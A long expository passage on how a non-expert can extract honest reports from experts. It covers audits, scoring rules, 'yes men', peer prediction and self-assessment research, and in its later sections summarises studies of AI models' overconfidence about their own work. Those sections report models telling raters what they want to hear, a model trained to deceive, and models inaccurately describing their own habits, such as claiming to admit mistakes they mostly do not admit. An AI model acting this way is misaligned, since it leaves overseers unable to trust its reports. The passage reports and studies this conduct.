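The manager must also keep auditing when it seems pointless. Suppose an audit costs her £2,000 and catching a false report saves her £40,000. Since her audits catch only half of false reports, auditing a false report saves her £20,000 on average, and she breaks even if one report in ten is false. If her audits succeed in making everyone honest, she will spend £2,000 on each one and find nothing. She will be tempted to stop, and the engineer will know it. She could avoid this problem by committing herself in advance,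 for example with a contract that obliges an outside firm to check a fixed share of the work.

Penalties for withholding information, as opposed to lying, can make people disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if they later discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of discovery makes the seller disclose less often. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing. A manager who fines her engineer and keeps the money does not face quite this problem, but the result is a reason not to assume that tougher penalties always produce more candour.

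### Paying for an honest probability

An audit treats a report as true or false, but the engineer may be unsure, and the manager would like to know how unsure. Under a proper scoring rule, the manager pays the engineer for a probability in such a way that he earns the most, on average, by giving the one he believes. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed such a score for weather forecasts in 1950.

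Let the engineer state a probability r that the migration will succeed. The manager starts with a fee of £1,000. If the migration succeeds, she deducts £1,000 × (1 − r)², and if it fails, she deducts £1,000 × r². Suppose he really believes that the probability is p. His average deduction, in thousands of pounds, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

His report does not affect the last term. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when r equals p, so he does best by reporting what he believes. If he believes 70% and says so, he earns £790 on average. He would earn £700 by claiming to be certain and £750 by saying 50%.

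The squares are essential because without them, an engineer who thought success more likely than not would earn the most on average by claiming to be certain of it. If he were paid £1,000 × r after a success and £1,000 × (1 − r) after a failure, and he believed success was 70% likely, he would earn £580 on average by saying 70% and £700 by saying 100%.

This payment also rewards the engineer for resolving his own doubts, and does so more directly than any of the other schemes. If he thinks the odds are even, he earns £750. If a further test would settle the matter, running it would earn him the full £1,000, so he should be willing to spend up to £250 on it.

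The fee has to be large compared with whatever else he gains from sounding confident. Suppose each extra percentage point of confidence earns him goodwill from his boss that he values at £2. He will overstate his probability by 10 points, or up to 100% if that is closer. His exaggeration doesn't keep growing as it did in the budget example, so if the manager knows its size, she can subtract the 10 points from any report below 100%. She can also multiply the fee by ten, which cuts the exaggeration to one point.

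An engineer might also be tempted to predict certain failure and then cause it, which would earn him the whole £1,000. The manager should therefore pay a separate bonus for success. That bonus depends on the result, not his forecast, so it doesn't tempt him to exaggerate.

Scoring can give people a reason to report honestly even about a one-time job, when they have no repeat business to protect. But somebody has to observe whether the job succeeded, because the deduction depends on it. The weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The manager can soon score a forecast about how the system handles its load, but may never be able to score one about whether the backups would survive a fire.

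She might use her own opinion in place of the missing outcome, but the score would then reward an accurate forecast of her opinion rather than of whether the backups would work. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the backups would work and a 90% chance that they will look fine to her. If she scores him on whether she is satisfied, his best report is 90%.

### Yes men

This is close to economists' main objection to their own case for incentives. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm judges them by subjective evaluation. The problem comes from the firm's attempt to make people work hard, and it can arise even if nobody is vain or enjoys flattery.

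Suppose a manager asks an engineer whether a new system is ready. He will be right 90% of the time if he investigates properly, but only 50% of the time if he guesses without investigating. The manager's own impression is right 70% of the time. She cannot see whether he investigated, so she pays him a bonus if his answer matches her impression.

This works well if he does not know what she thinks. A hard-working engineer matches her impression 66% of the time and an idle one 50%, so the bonus rewards effort. But he attends her meetings and hears her talk about the project. Suppose he can guess her impression correctly 80% of the time. When his guess and his finding disagree, she is about twice as likely to agree with the guess as with the finding, so he earns more by reporting the guess. He could skip the investigation and still match her impression more often than an engineer who worked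 hard and reported honestly.

So she hears her own opinion from someone who seems to have reached it independently, and becomes more confident for no good reason. This does the most harm when he disagrees with her, which is when an honest report would have been most useful. Companies that train AI models on human ratings run a similar risk, since an answer can earn a high rating by agreeing with the rater.

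Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. An engineer on a flat salary can contradict his manager without losing a bonus, but he also earns no bonus for investigating. Prendergast also predicted that firms would centralise more decisions, presumably because subordinates' advice becomes less valuable.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a better contract avoids this choice. They describe "integrity contracts" under which a worker both makes an effort and reports truthfully, so the conflict is not inevitable in Prendergast's kind of model. But to design such a contract correctly, an overseer has to know a good deal about what the worker can observe.

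Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that markets punish firms full of yes men, which lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments get no such feedback. The argument is sound but limited. Profits arrive late and depend on thousands of decisions, so a manager cannot learn from a bankruptcy which of her engineers was agreeing with her to please her. Block also makes an important concession by relying on results that eventually show who was right.

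### When the outcome never arrives, or the agent is wrong

The schemes differ in how much they depend on such results and in how they handle an agent who believes his own false report.

| Scheme | If the outcome never arrives | If the agent is sincerely mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Can work if the manager already knows the agent's bias | Passes the mistake on |
| Checkable evidence | Works if the evidence can be read on the day | Helps if the evidence exposes the mistake |
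| Random audits | Work if the auditor can establish the truth | Cannot deter the mistake, but can measure how common it is |
| Scoring rule | Fails | Costs the agent money and, over many tasks, exposes overconfidence |

Cheap talk doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome, because the engineer's pay doesn't depend on whether he is right. But the manager must learn about his bias from another source, such as the terms of his contract, since she will never see how far his past figures were from the truth. Even if he had no bias, she would learn only what he believes, including anything he is wrong about.

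Checkable evidence is the most robust of the four when outcomes are missing. She can see from a log that same day what the tests found, and she can give it to someone who will read it differently from the engineer. This protects her if the log is misread, but she can still be misled if the wrong tests were chosen. A perfect score from tests on one data centre would have looked as reassuring to SABIS as to the TSB board.

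The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can discover the truth by looking harder, as she can when she reruns a test. If she can form only an impression, the engineer has an incentive to please her as well as the manager. Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, but audits of randomly chosen reports can show the manager how common false reports are. If the auditor detects half of all false reports, never condemns a true one, and finds 10% of the sample false, then about 20% of all reports are false. The manager can use that figure in Bayes' rule whether the false reports are lies or mistakes.

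She can also combine audits with scoring. If checking every report is too expensive, she can check one in ten, chosen at random after the engineer has stated his probability, and pay only for that one, at ten times the usual fee. Each possible answer still earns him the same amount on average, so he still does best by stating the probability he believes, as long as he does not mind the extra risk.

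Sometimes she can produce the missing outcome herself. There may never be a fire, but she can order the engineer to rehearse restoring the whole system from the backups, and she doesn't need to read code to see whether it works again. When work can't be rehearsed or rerun, even the best incentives can only get the engineer to tell her what he believes, and she would have to ask someone else whether he is right.

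## The view that other people's reports can stand in for expertise

Most people ask someone else when they cannot judge a matter themselves, and some philosophers have argued that this is the rational thing to do. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, although he has no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

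Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for his belief, even if she could not follow his reasons herself. She knows that he has done the kind of inquiry that produces evidence. Learning that he believes a claim does not strengthen the case for the claim itself, so if she relies on one person who relies on another, somebody at the end of the chain must have the evidence.

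Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If rational belief required personal evidence, even the people who produced the result could not rationally believe it.

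Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to the expert, and should not diagnose her own illness after reading a little about it. She may raise objections, but only the expert can judge them. Our manager would therefore have to accept her engineer's answer even if her doubt still seemed sound to her. Hardwig makes an exception when the layperson has grounds to think that the expert is lying, protecting colleagues or hiding a mistake. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument and ignore the motive.

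This shows that deferring is reasonable once the manager has good reasons to trust someone. But Wentworth asked where she would get those reasons, and Hardwig admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers five things that might give a novice reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them.

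Most of what an expert says in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She can still notice which expert leaves objections unanswered, the test that Wentworth's critics also proposed. Goldman puts less weight on quick and smooth replies, because well-coached witnesses give those too. Our manager has only one engineer, so she has no argument to watch unless she hires a rival to question him. Even then, she could tell that he had replied but not whether his reply made sense.

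Appraisals include degrees, licences and references. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. A French physician of the 1760s could have had excellent credentials and still thought inoculation absurd, because his examiners thought so too.

Interests are easier for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies choosing to study their most promising drugs could explain some of that gap, but a reader should still be less impressed by a favourable study that a company paid for. The manager can discount her engineer's report in the same way if his bonus depends on the launch date. A reviewer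 with no stake in the launch may still know nothing about migrations. If everyone in a field exaggerates to attract funding, an outsider will struggle to notice.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He answers the objection that a novice cannot judge an expert's past answers by arguing that a question can be esoteric now and easy later. In 2000, few people could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, someone who could never have repaired an air conditioner can feel that it is working again.

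A good record can also come from luck, because a large enough crowd of people guessing at yes-or-no questions will include someone who gets them all right. But Goldman points out that many of the questions experts face have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor who repeatedly picks an effective drug from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing.

The other sources become much more useful once the novice has confirmed a few experts by their track records. She then has grounds to trust the people those experts train and their opinions of other experts, and some reason to care how many experts agree. Without any track records, a consensus could come from people who had all certified one another.

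The manager may struggle to find a record that applies. Her engineer may have completed twenty migrations for shops, but she may not know whether a bank's migration differs in ways that matter. With credence goods such as brake repairs, the record itself can mislead, because customers may not know that their brake shoes were replaced too early. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the court to look up how often each witness has been right.

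### When a second opinion adds something

If the manager cannot get a track record, she may ask several people and go with the majority. Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He demonstrates this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that X endorses a claim and Y then endorses it too. Y's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

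P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement does not change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases.

In the migration example, the engineer's report of success raised the probability of success from 50% to 62%. If a colleague backs the engineer 80% of the time whether or not he is right, the colleague's support leaves the probability at 62%. Support from a colleague who backs the engineer 90% of the time when the engineer is right, but only 50% of the time when he is wrong, raises it to 75%. This second colleague need not have run his own tests. He could have read the engineer's results, as long as he would have objected to some of the bad ones.

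The same problem affects reviewers who try to find faults. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a serious fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

which gives 19.5% for a correlation of 0.5. The last column of the table assumes that half of all systems have a serious fault and that reviewers never report one that isn't there.

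| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss the fault | Chance of a fault after both find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |

In the bottom row, the second review does not lower the chance of a fault, which would also be 23% if a single reviewer had found nothing.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if neither reviewer has learned to look for a type of fault that makes up about 18% of the total, and each independently misses 15% of the rest. A hundred such reviewers would still miss 18% of all faults. The manager would do better to replace the second reviewer with a weaker one who misses half of all faults, but independently of the first, because the two together would miss only 15%.

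A non-expert can find out a good deal about the reviewers' independence without reading code. She can ask where they trained, which tests they ran, and whether they talked to each other or to the engineer. She can also keep the first review from the second reviewer until he has finished his own. But she cannot measure how correlated the reviewers' errors are by counting how often they agree, since two reviewers who agree may both be right. For that she would need some systems whose faults she already knew, perhaps because another expert had planted them.

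Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that followers' opinions are not always worthless. He thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose two consultants disagree about whether a new system is ready, and the manager has no idea which is right. Five of her colleagues haven't looked at the system and cannot follow either argument, but they have worked with both consultants, and each backs the one he trusts. If each colleague has a 60% chance of trusting the right consultant, and they choose independently, then a four-to-one vote makes it 77% likely that the favoured consultant is right.

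Goldman's calculation still holds for a colleague who would have copied that consultant no matter how bad the consultant was. So the manager needs to know why people agree with an expert as well as how many do. Goldman expects hidden dependence to be common, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person even if they have never met each other.

### Reports that pass through several people

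Several independent reports provide more information than one, but a single report loses information as it passes from person to person. In the 1960s the economists Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson studied how messages and orders degrade as they pass through the layers of an organisation. Williamson used this loss to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely.

If each layer of management passes on 90% of what it receives, only 59% (0.9⁵) of the original information is left after five layers. Each 10% loss is easy to excuse because managers have to shorten what they hear before passing it on. The person at the top sees only a short, clear summary that doesn't show how much is missing.

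The loss is worse when it runs in one direction. Downs expected this because officials who want promotion play up good news and play down bad. Suppose half of all projects have a serious problem. Good news always reaches the top, but each layer passes on bad news only 90% of the time and otherwise reports that all is well. With one layer, a director who hears that all is well faces a 9% chance of a problem. With five layers, the chance is 29%.

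She can reduce the loss by skipping layers or by using a second chain. If two five-layer chains each lose the bad news 41% of the time, independently of each other, both will lose it only 17% of the time. Asking for the original document is even easier. The TSB directors would not have needed technical knowledge to notice the caveats in the suppliers' assurances.

### Scoring reporters against one another

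Independent reviewers still need a reason to work hard and report honestly. The manager could score their forecasts against the outcome, as she did with the engineer's, but sometimes there is no outcome to use. If she instead pays two reviewers for agreeing with each other, each may report what they expect the other to say rather than what they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of people who earn money when their labels for a picture match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx, but expects the others to see only a lynx, will do better to write "lynx".

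Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, get round this problem with a method they call peer prediction. Their example can be applied to reviewers of a computer system. Suppose half of all systems are sound and half are weak, and that a reviewer gets a good impression of 85% of sound systems and 45% of weak ones. Good impressions are so common that a reviewer with a bad one still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer's will be good, so he would say "good" if the manager paid him for agreeing with that reviewer.

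Under peer prediction, he tells her only whether his impression was good or bad, and she turns his answer into a forecast of what the second reviewer will say. She forecasts a 71% chance that the second reviewer will say "good" if he says "good", and a 54% chance if he says "bad". She scores the forecast against the second reviewer's answer, using the £1,000 fee and squared deductions from the engineer's contract. As long as the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a bad impression earns £751 on average by saying "bad" and £720 by saying "good". He doesn't have to calculate anything, but he has to trust her calculations.

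The £31 difference would not outweigh much pressure from a friend on the project, but she can raise the fee, as she could with the engineer. Miller and colleagues suggest raising payments to overcome conflicts of interest and to get reviewers to make an effort. She also has to know figures such as the 85% and 45%, which she might estimate from a long history of reviews.

A more serious weakness is that honesty is a reviewer's best policy only if the other reviewer is honest. If both call every system good, each earns £917 every time, compared with an average of £780 when both are honest, and neither can earn more by being the only one to tell the truth. The manager then pays more for reports that contain no information about quality. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early versions of the method often had this flaw, and that Jurca and Faltings removed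 some of the bad outcomes in 2009 by using three peers. Reviewers may also coordinate on something easier to observe than quality, such as the neatness of the documentation, and would then agree very often.

Reporters can all end up giving the same answer without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses reporters who are paid for agreeing and must reduce a fine-grained impression, such as the quality of an essay, to "high" or "low". Suppose most people have a fairly lenient threshold for "high". Someone whose impression falls exactly on that threshold will expect others to say "high", so he lowers his own threshold slightly. Others do the same, and eventually everyone says "high" about everything.

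Laboratory evidence is also discouraging. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer prediction payments. The test was somewhat unfair to peer prediction, because the task took little effort and nobody told the participants that honesty could be profitable if everyone was honest.

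The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a different scheme in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a manager asks 100 engineers whether they have ever signed off a test that they did not run. They typically predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" scores ln(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41, and "no" scores ln(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13. An engineer who has done it will probably take his own case as a sign that the practice is fairly common, and so expect other people to underestimate it. That gives him a reason to say yes. A separate reward for accurate predictions keeps him from distorting his prediction.

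*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. The result is promising, but people know whether they recognise a name, whereas an engineer can be wrong about whether his backups would survive a fire.

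After reviewing more than 25 such schemes, Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, mainly because most are so complicated that respondents cannot see how their answers affect their pay. One of the better results came from a trial of 1,284 people. Some were paid the most when their forecasts matched those of a separate group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they were more accurate than participants who received no reward for accuracy. But the trial therefore relied on track records, Goldman's best source of evidence, as well as on comparing people with their peers.

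Training can push AI models towards whatever a scoring rule rewards, even if they don't understand the rule. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, possibly much weaker, model predict the answer of a third. If every model gave the same answer every time, and the predicting model had learned to expect this, they would all score zero, so models are not rewarded for calling everything good. Retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on these scores restored most of the truthfulness it had lost when it was trained to deceive, even when the predicting model was much smaller, with only 135 million parameters.

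Their proof that honesty earns the most assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. If those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately the best policy in a large and varied enough group. But honest members report what they believe, and a mistake they all share helps predict their answers as well as a truth would. TSB's IT staff did not think that testing only one data centre was a risk. If the board had scored any two of them against each other, both could have honestly answered that the tests were adequate and earned a good fee for agreeing.

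## Do people and AI models know how competent they are?

An honest report can still be inaccurate if the agent misjudges his own work. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people know their own abilities, and researchers have recently begun to measure the same thing in AI models.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each carry out 100 migrations, of which 50 succeed. Before each one, they state the probability that it will work. Anna says 50% every time. Ben says 95% before 50 of his migrations, 40 of which succeed, and 75% before the other 50, 10 of which succeed.

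Anna is perfectly calibrated, because her stated confidence matches her success rate. But she has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Ben is badly calibrated. He is 85% confident on average but succeeds half the time, so he is overconfident by 35 percentage points. But he can partly tell which jobs will go well.

Researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and calculating how often the success had the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Anna scores 0.5. Ben scores 0.8, because his successes have the higher confidence in 64% of pairs and tie in another 32%.

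A manager who has kept a record of Ben's forecasts can correct them by reading his 95% as 80% and his 75% as 20%, but no record can make Anna's forecasts more useful. Without a record, the manager would do better to listen to Anna. Under the scoring contract with a £1,000 fee and squared deductions, Anna would earn £750 on average and Ben only about £680. If Ben corrected his own numbers, he would earn £840 on average.

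### How well people rate themselves

Doctors in many countries have to decide for themselves what further training they need, so it matters whether they know their own weaknesses. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or a supervisor's opinion. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one.

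In one of the studies, 50 Australian general practitioners rated their understanding of terms from evidence-based medicine, then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know their ratings. The explanations rarely matched the ratings and never exceeded them. Other doctors judged themselves more accurately. American doctors who thought they had good language and cultural skills were much more likely to have satisfied patients. Several studies found that self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones, so patients who choose a surgeon by how confident he sounds may choose badly.

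Counting results in this way may make doctors seem worse at judging themselves than they are, because small studies often miss weak relationships. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering students, employees, athletes and others. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. One study that Davis and colleagues reviewed had 62 participants and found a correlation of 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A study of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.29 more than a third of the time.

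A correlation of 0.29 is still not much help to an overseer. Assuming that self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve, a manager who picked whichever of two engineers rated himself higher would get the better one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin.

People judge some of their abilities better than others. The correlation was 0.63 for competence in a language, which would make the manager right 72% of the time, but 0.22 for medical skills and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan found that people judged themselves better when the question was specific, the task was simple and familiar, and the scoring was objective. A bank migration is neither simple nor familiar, but the manager can at least make her questions specific, for example by asking how long it would take to restore yesterday's backup instead of whether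 the engineer is good at backups.

These correlations mostly compare people with one another. They show how well an engineer knows his rank among engineers, which is useful for hiring. But when he tells his manager that a migration is finished, she needs to know whether he can tell which of his own jobs went badly, and the correlations provide less evidence about that.

### Are the least skilled the least aware?

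Davis and colleagues' finding about the least skilled doctors fits the famous claim made by Kruger and Dunning (1999) in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They asked 65 Cornell University students to rate 30 jokes, and compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The students who agreed least with the comedians scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than only 12% of the group, but placed themselves at the 58th. Tests of grammar and logic gave similar results.

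Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that doing something well often takes the same skills as telling whether it has been done well. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and fail to notice them. Wentworth's problem therefore also applies to self-assessment, since incompetent people cannot recognise expertise in themselves or in others.

The results look less dramatic in raw scores than in percentiles. Fortune (2023) reports that on a 20-question logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter of students got 10 right on average and the highest-scoring quarter got 17. Both groups guessed they had got about 14 right.

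Critics argue that this pattern is mostly a statistical effect. If everybody guesses that they scored 14, whatever their actual score, the weak students will overestimate themselves and the strong ones will underestimate themselves, even though neither group knows anything about its own performance. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever self-ratings are only weakly correlated with performance.

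*The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a later meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.32 between the two. The lowest quarter of performers overestimated their rank by 37 percentile points, and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 20. Suppose everyone places themselves about 9 points too high, and their placements otherwise follow their true rank only as closely as a correlation of 0.32 implies. The lowest quarter would then overestimate by about 34 points, and the highest would underestimate by about 17. These two assumptions would account for most of the effect, even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own performance.

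Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection and replied that a purely statistical effect would produce equal errors at the top and the bottom, whereas the errors at the bottom were much larger. But a general tendency to overrate oneself would also make the errors unequal, as the 9 points do here. Their better evidence is an experiment in which they taught logic to some of the students. As the weak students improved, they became better at recognising how limited their ability was.

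According to The Psychologist, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala also object that the typical study uses the same test to sort people into groups and to measure how wrong they are about themselves. A competent student who has a bad day then lands in the bottom group, where his reasonable opinion of himself looks inflated. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people with one test and measuring their errors with another. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence, but Hiller (2023) disputes their analysis in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*.

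Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, points out that people who make more mistakes have more mistakes to overlook. They can therefore overestimate their scores by more than other people do, even if they are just as good at noticing their own errors. If everyone fails to notice four in ten of their errors, someone with ten wrong answers will overestimate his score by four, and someone with three wrong answers by about one.

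### What AI models predict about their own work

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. AI models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks by editing files and running commands, and developers want to know in advance which tasks the models will fail.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. They were like Ben, though worse at telling which tasks they would solve.

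The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row for similar tasks. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline any contract. It was able to do half of the tasks, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract, and an average of 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could fulfil. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

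However, Sonnet's discrimination did not improve. It earned more because it became choosier, which made better use of the limited discrimination it already had. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, so the problem was the probabilities themselves. Every model remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks that involved repairing real software. After every step, the researchers asked each model how likely it was to succeed. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the work, but all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Discrimination recovered in several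 of them when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answers they had submitted.

Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling successes from failures as they worked, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. A manager who hears halfway through a project that it is going better than expected should treat that report with caution, because some agents become more hopeful whether or not they are succeeding.

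Barkan and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They cite an experiment by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right. Nobody seems to have compared people and models on long coding tasks, which would cost far more.

### Does it help to look at the finished work?

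An agent that cannot predict success might still recognise it afterwards. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult software repairs. They had a model attempt each repair and asked other copies of the same model to estimate its chance of success. Some copies saw only the task, some saw the finished repair, and some saw the repair and were told to look for bugs before estimating.

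The table shows the average estimates, with discrimination in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini's 77% against an actual 22% is the most striking figure, but its discrimination of 0.51 is a bigger problem for an overseer. She could learn from a record of past repairs that 77% means 22% in practice, but she would still have almost no idea which repairs had worked.

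Seeing the finished repair did not clearly help any of the models. All three had slightly better discrimination before the work than after it, although 100 tasks are too few to establish that the difference is real. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises a model's confidence. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success on the grounds that anyone was unlikely to find the right name for a browser setting without looking it up. After seeing a tidy repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

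Another reason may be that a competent agent fixes the faults it notices before handing over the work, so the faults that remain are mostly ones it cannot see. By the time the engineer in the migration example says "finished and tested", he has dealt with everything his tests revealed, so asking him to look again will help only if he looks in a different way.

Hunting for bugs is one such way, and it sometimes worked well. One repair to a library catalogue added a missing field in a single line. After an ordinary check, the estimated chance that the repair worked was 85%. After a bug hunt, which found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, the estimate was 25%, and the repair did fail. Across the three models, bug hunting reduced the share of failed repairs that were given a 70% or higher chance of working from 72% to 45%.

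But lower estimates are not necessarily better informed. The bug hunt reduced GPT's confidence by 11 percentage points on good repairs and 12 points on bad ones, which is no better than subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. Correcting the ordinary estimates against known outcomes improved their calibration far more than the bug hunt did. Like Anna's estimates, though, the corrected ones were right on average but of little use for judging a particular repair.

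With Gemini, the bug hunt lowered confidence by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 points on good ones. With Claude, the drops were 16 and 8 points. This difference would be informative if it were replicated, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The bug hunt cost 52 cents a repair, about twice as much as an ordinary check, so an overseer could easily afford to try it on more tasks.

When copies of Claude watched the work in progress, their average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment had grown more confident, but one difference is that they were forecasting the outcome of their own ongoing work. Claude's confidence fell by nearly as much on failures as on successes, so its later estimates were little better than its earlier, more optimistic ones at telling the two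 apart.

A model might also overrate its work because it favours its own style. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about both sets, so favouritism cannot explain most of the overconfidence. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and found that the models still preferred their own output to better work by people. An overseer who asks a model to choose between its draft and an employee's may therefore discard the better one.

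### Do models know their own habits?

An overseer may want to know how an agent usually behaves, in addition to whether it will succeed at a given task. If it reliably admits mistakes, for example, she can worry less when it reports none. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what 14 models said about their habits with what they did on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Its questionnaire covered 23 kinds of behaviour and asked each model how it typically behaves, not how it should behave.

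One question was how the model responds when a user points out a problem with its earlier work. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they name their mistake and correct it, but they did so in only 22.9% of the cases the researchers observed. In the other cases, they might, for instance, make the change without accepting fault. Every model gave admission as its most common response, with one tie, but admission was actually the most common response for only one of them.

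Song and colleagues are cautious about concluding that models describe an ideal assistant instead of themselves, because some of the answers were unflattering. In about three-quarters of their answers, the models said that they present a first result without visibly checking it, which is what they usually did.

Overall, a model's description matched its own most common behaviour on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The descriptions were almost as accurate for other models, matching the behaviour of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time. The models may know how AI assistants tend to behave without knowing their own particular habits.

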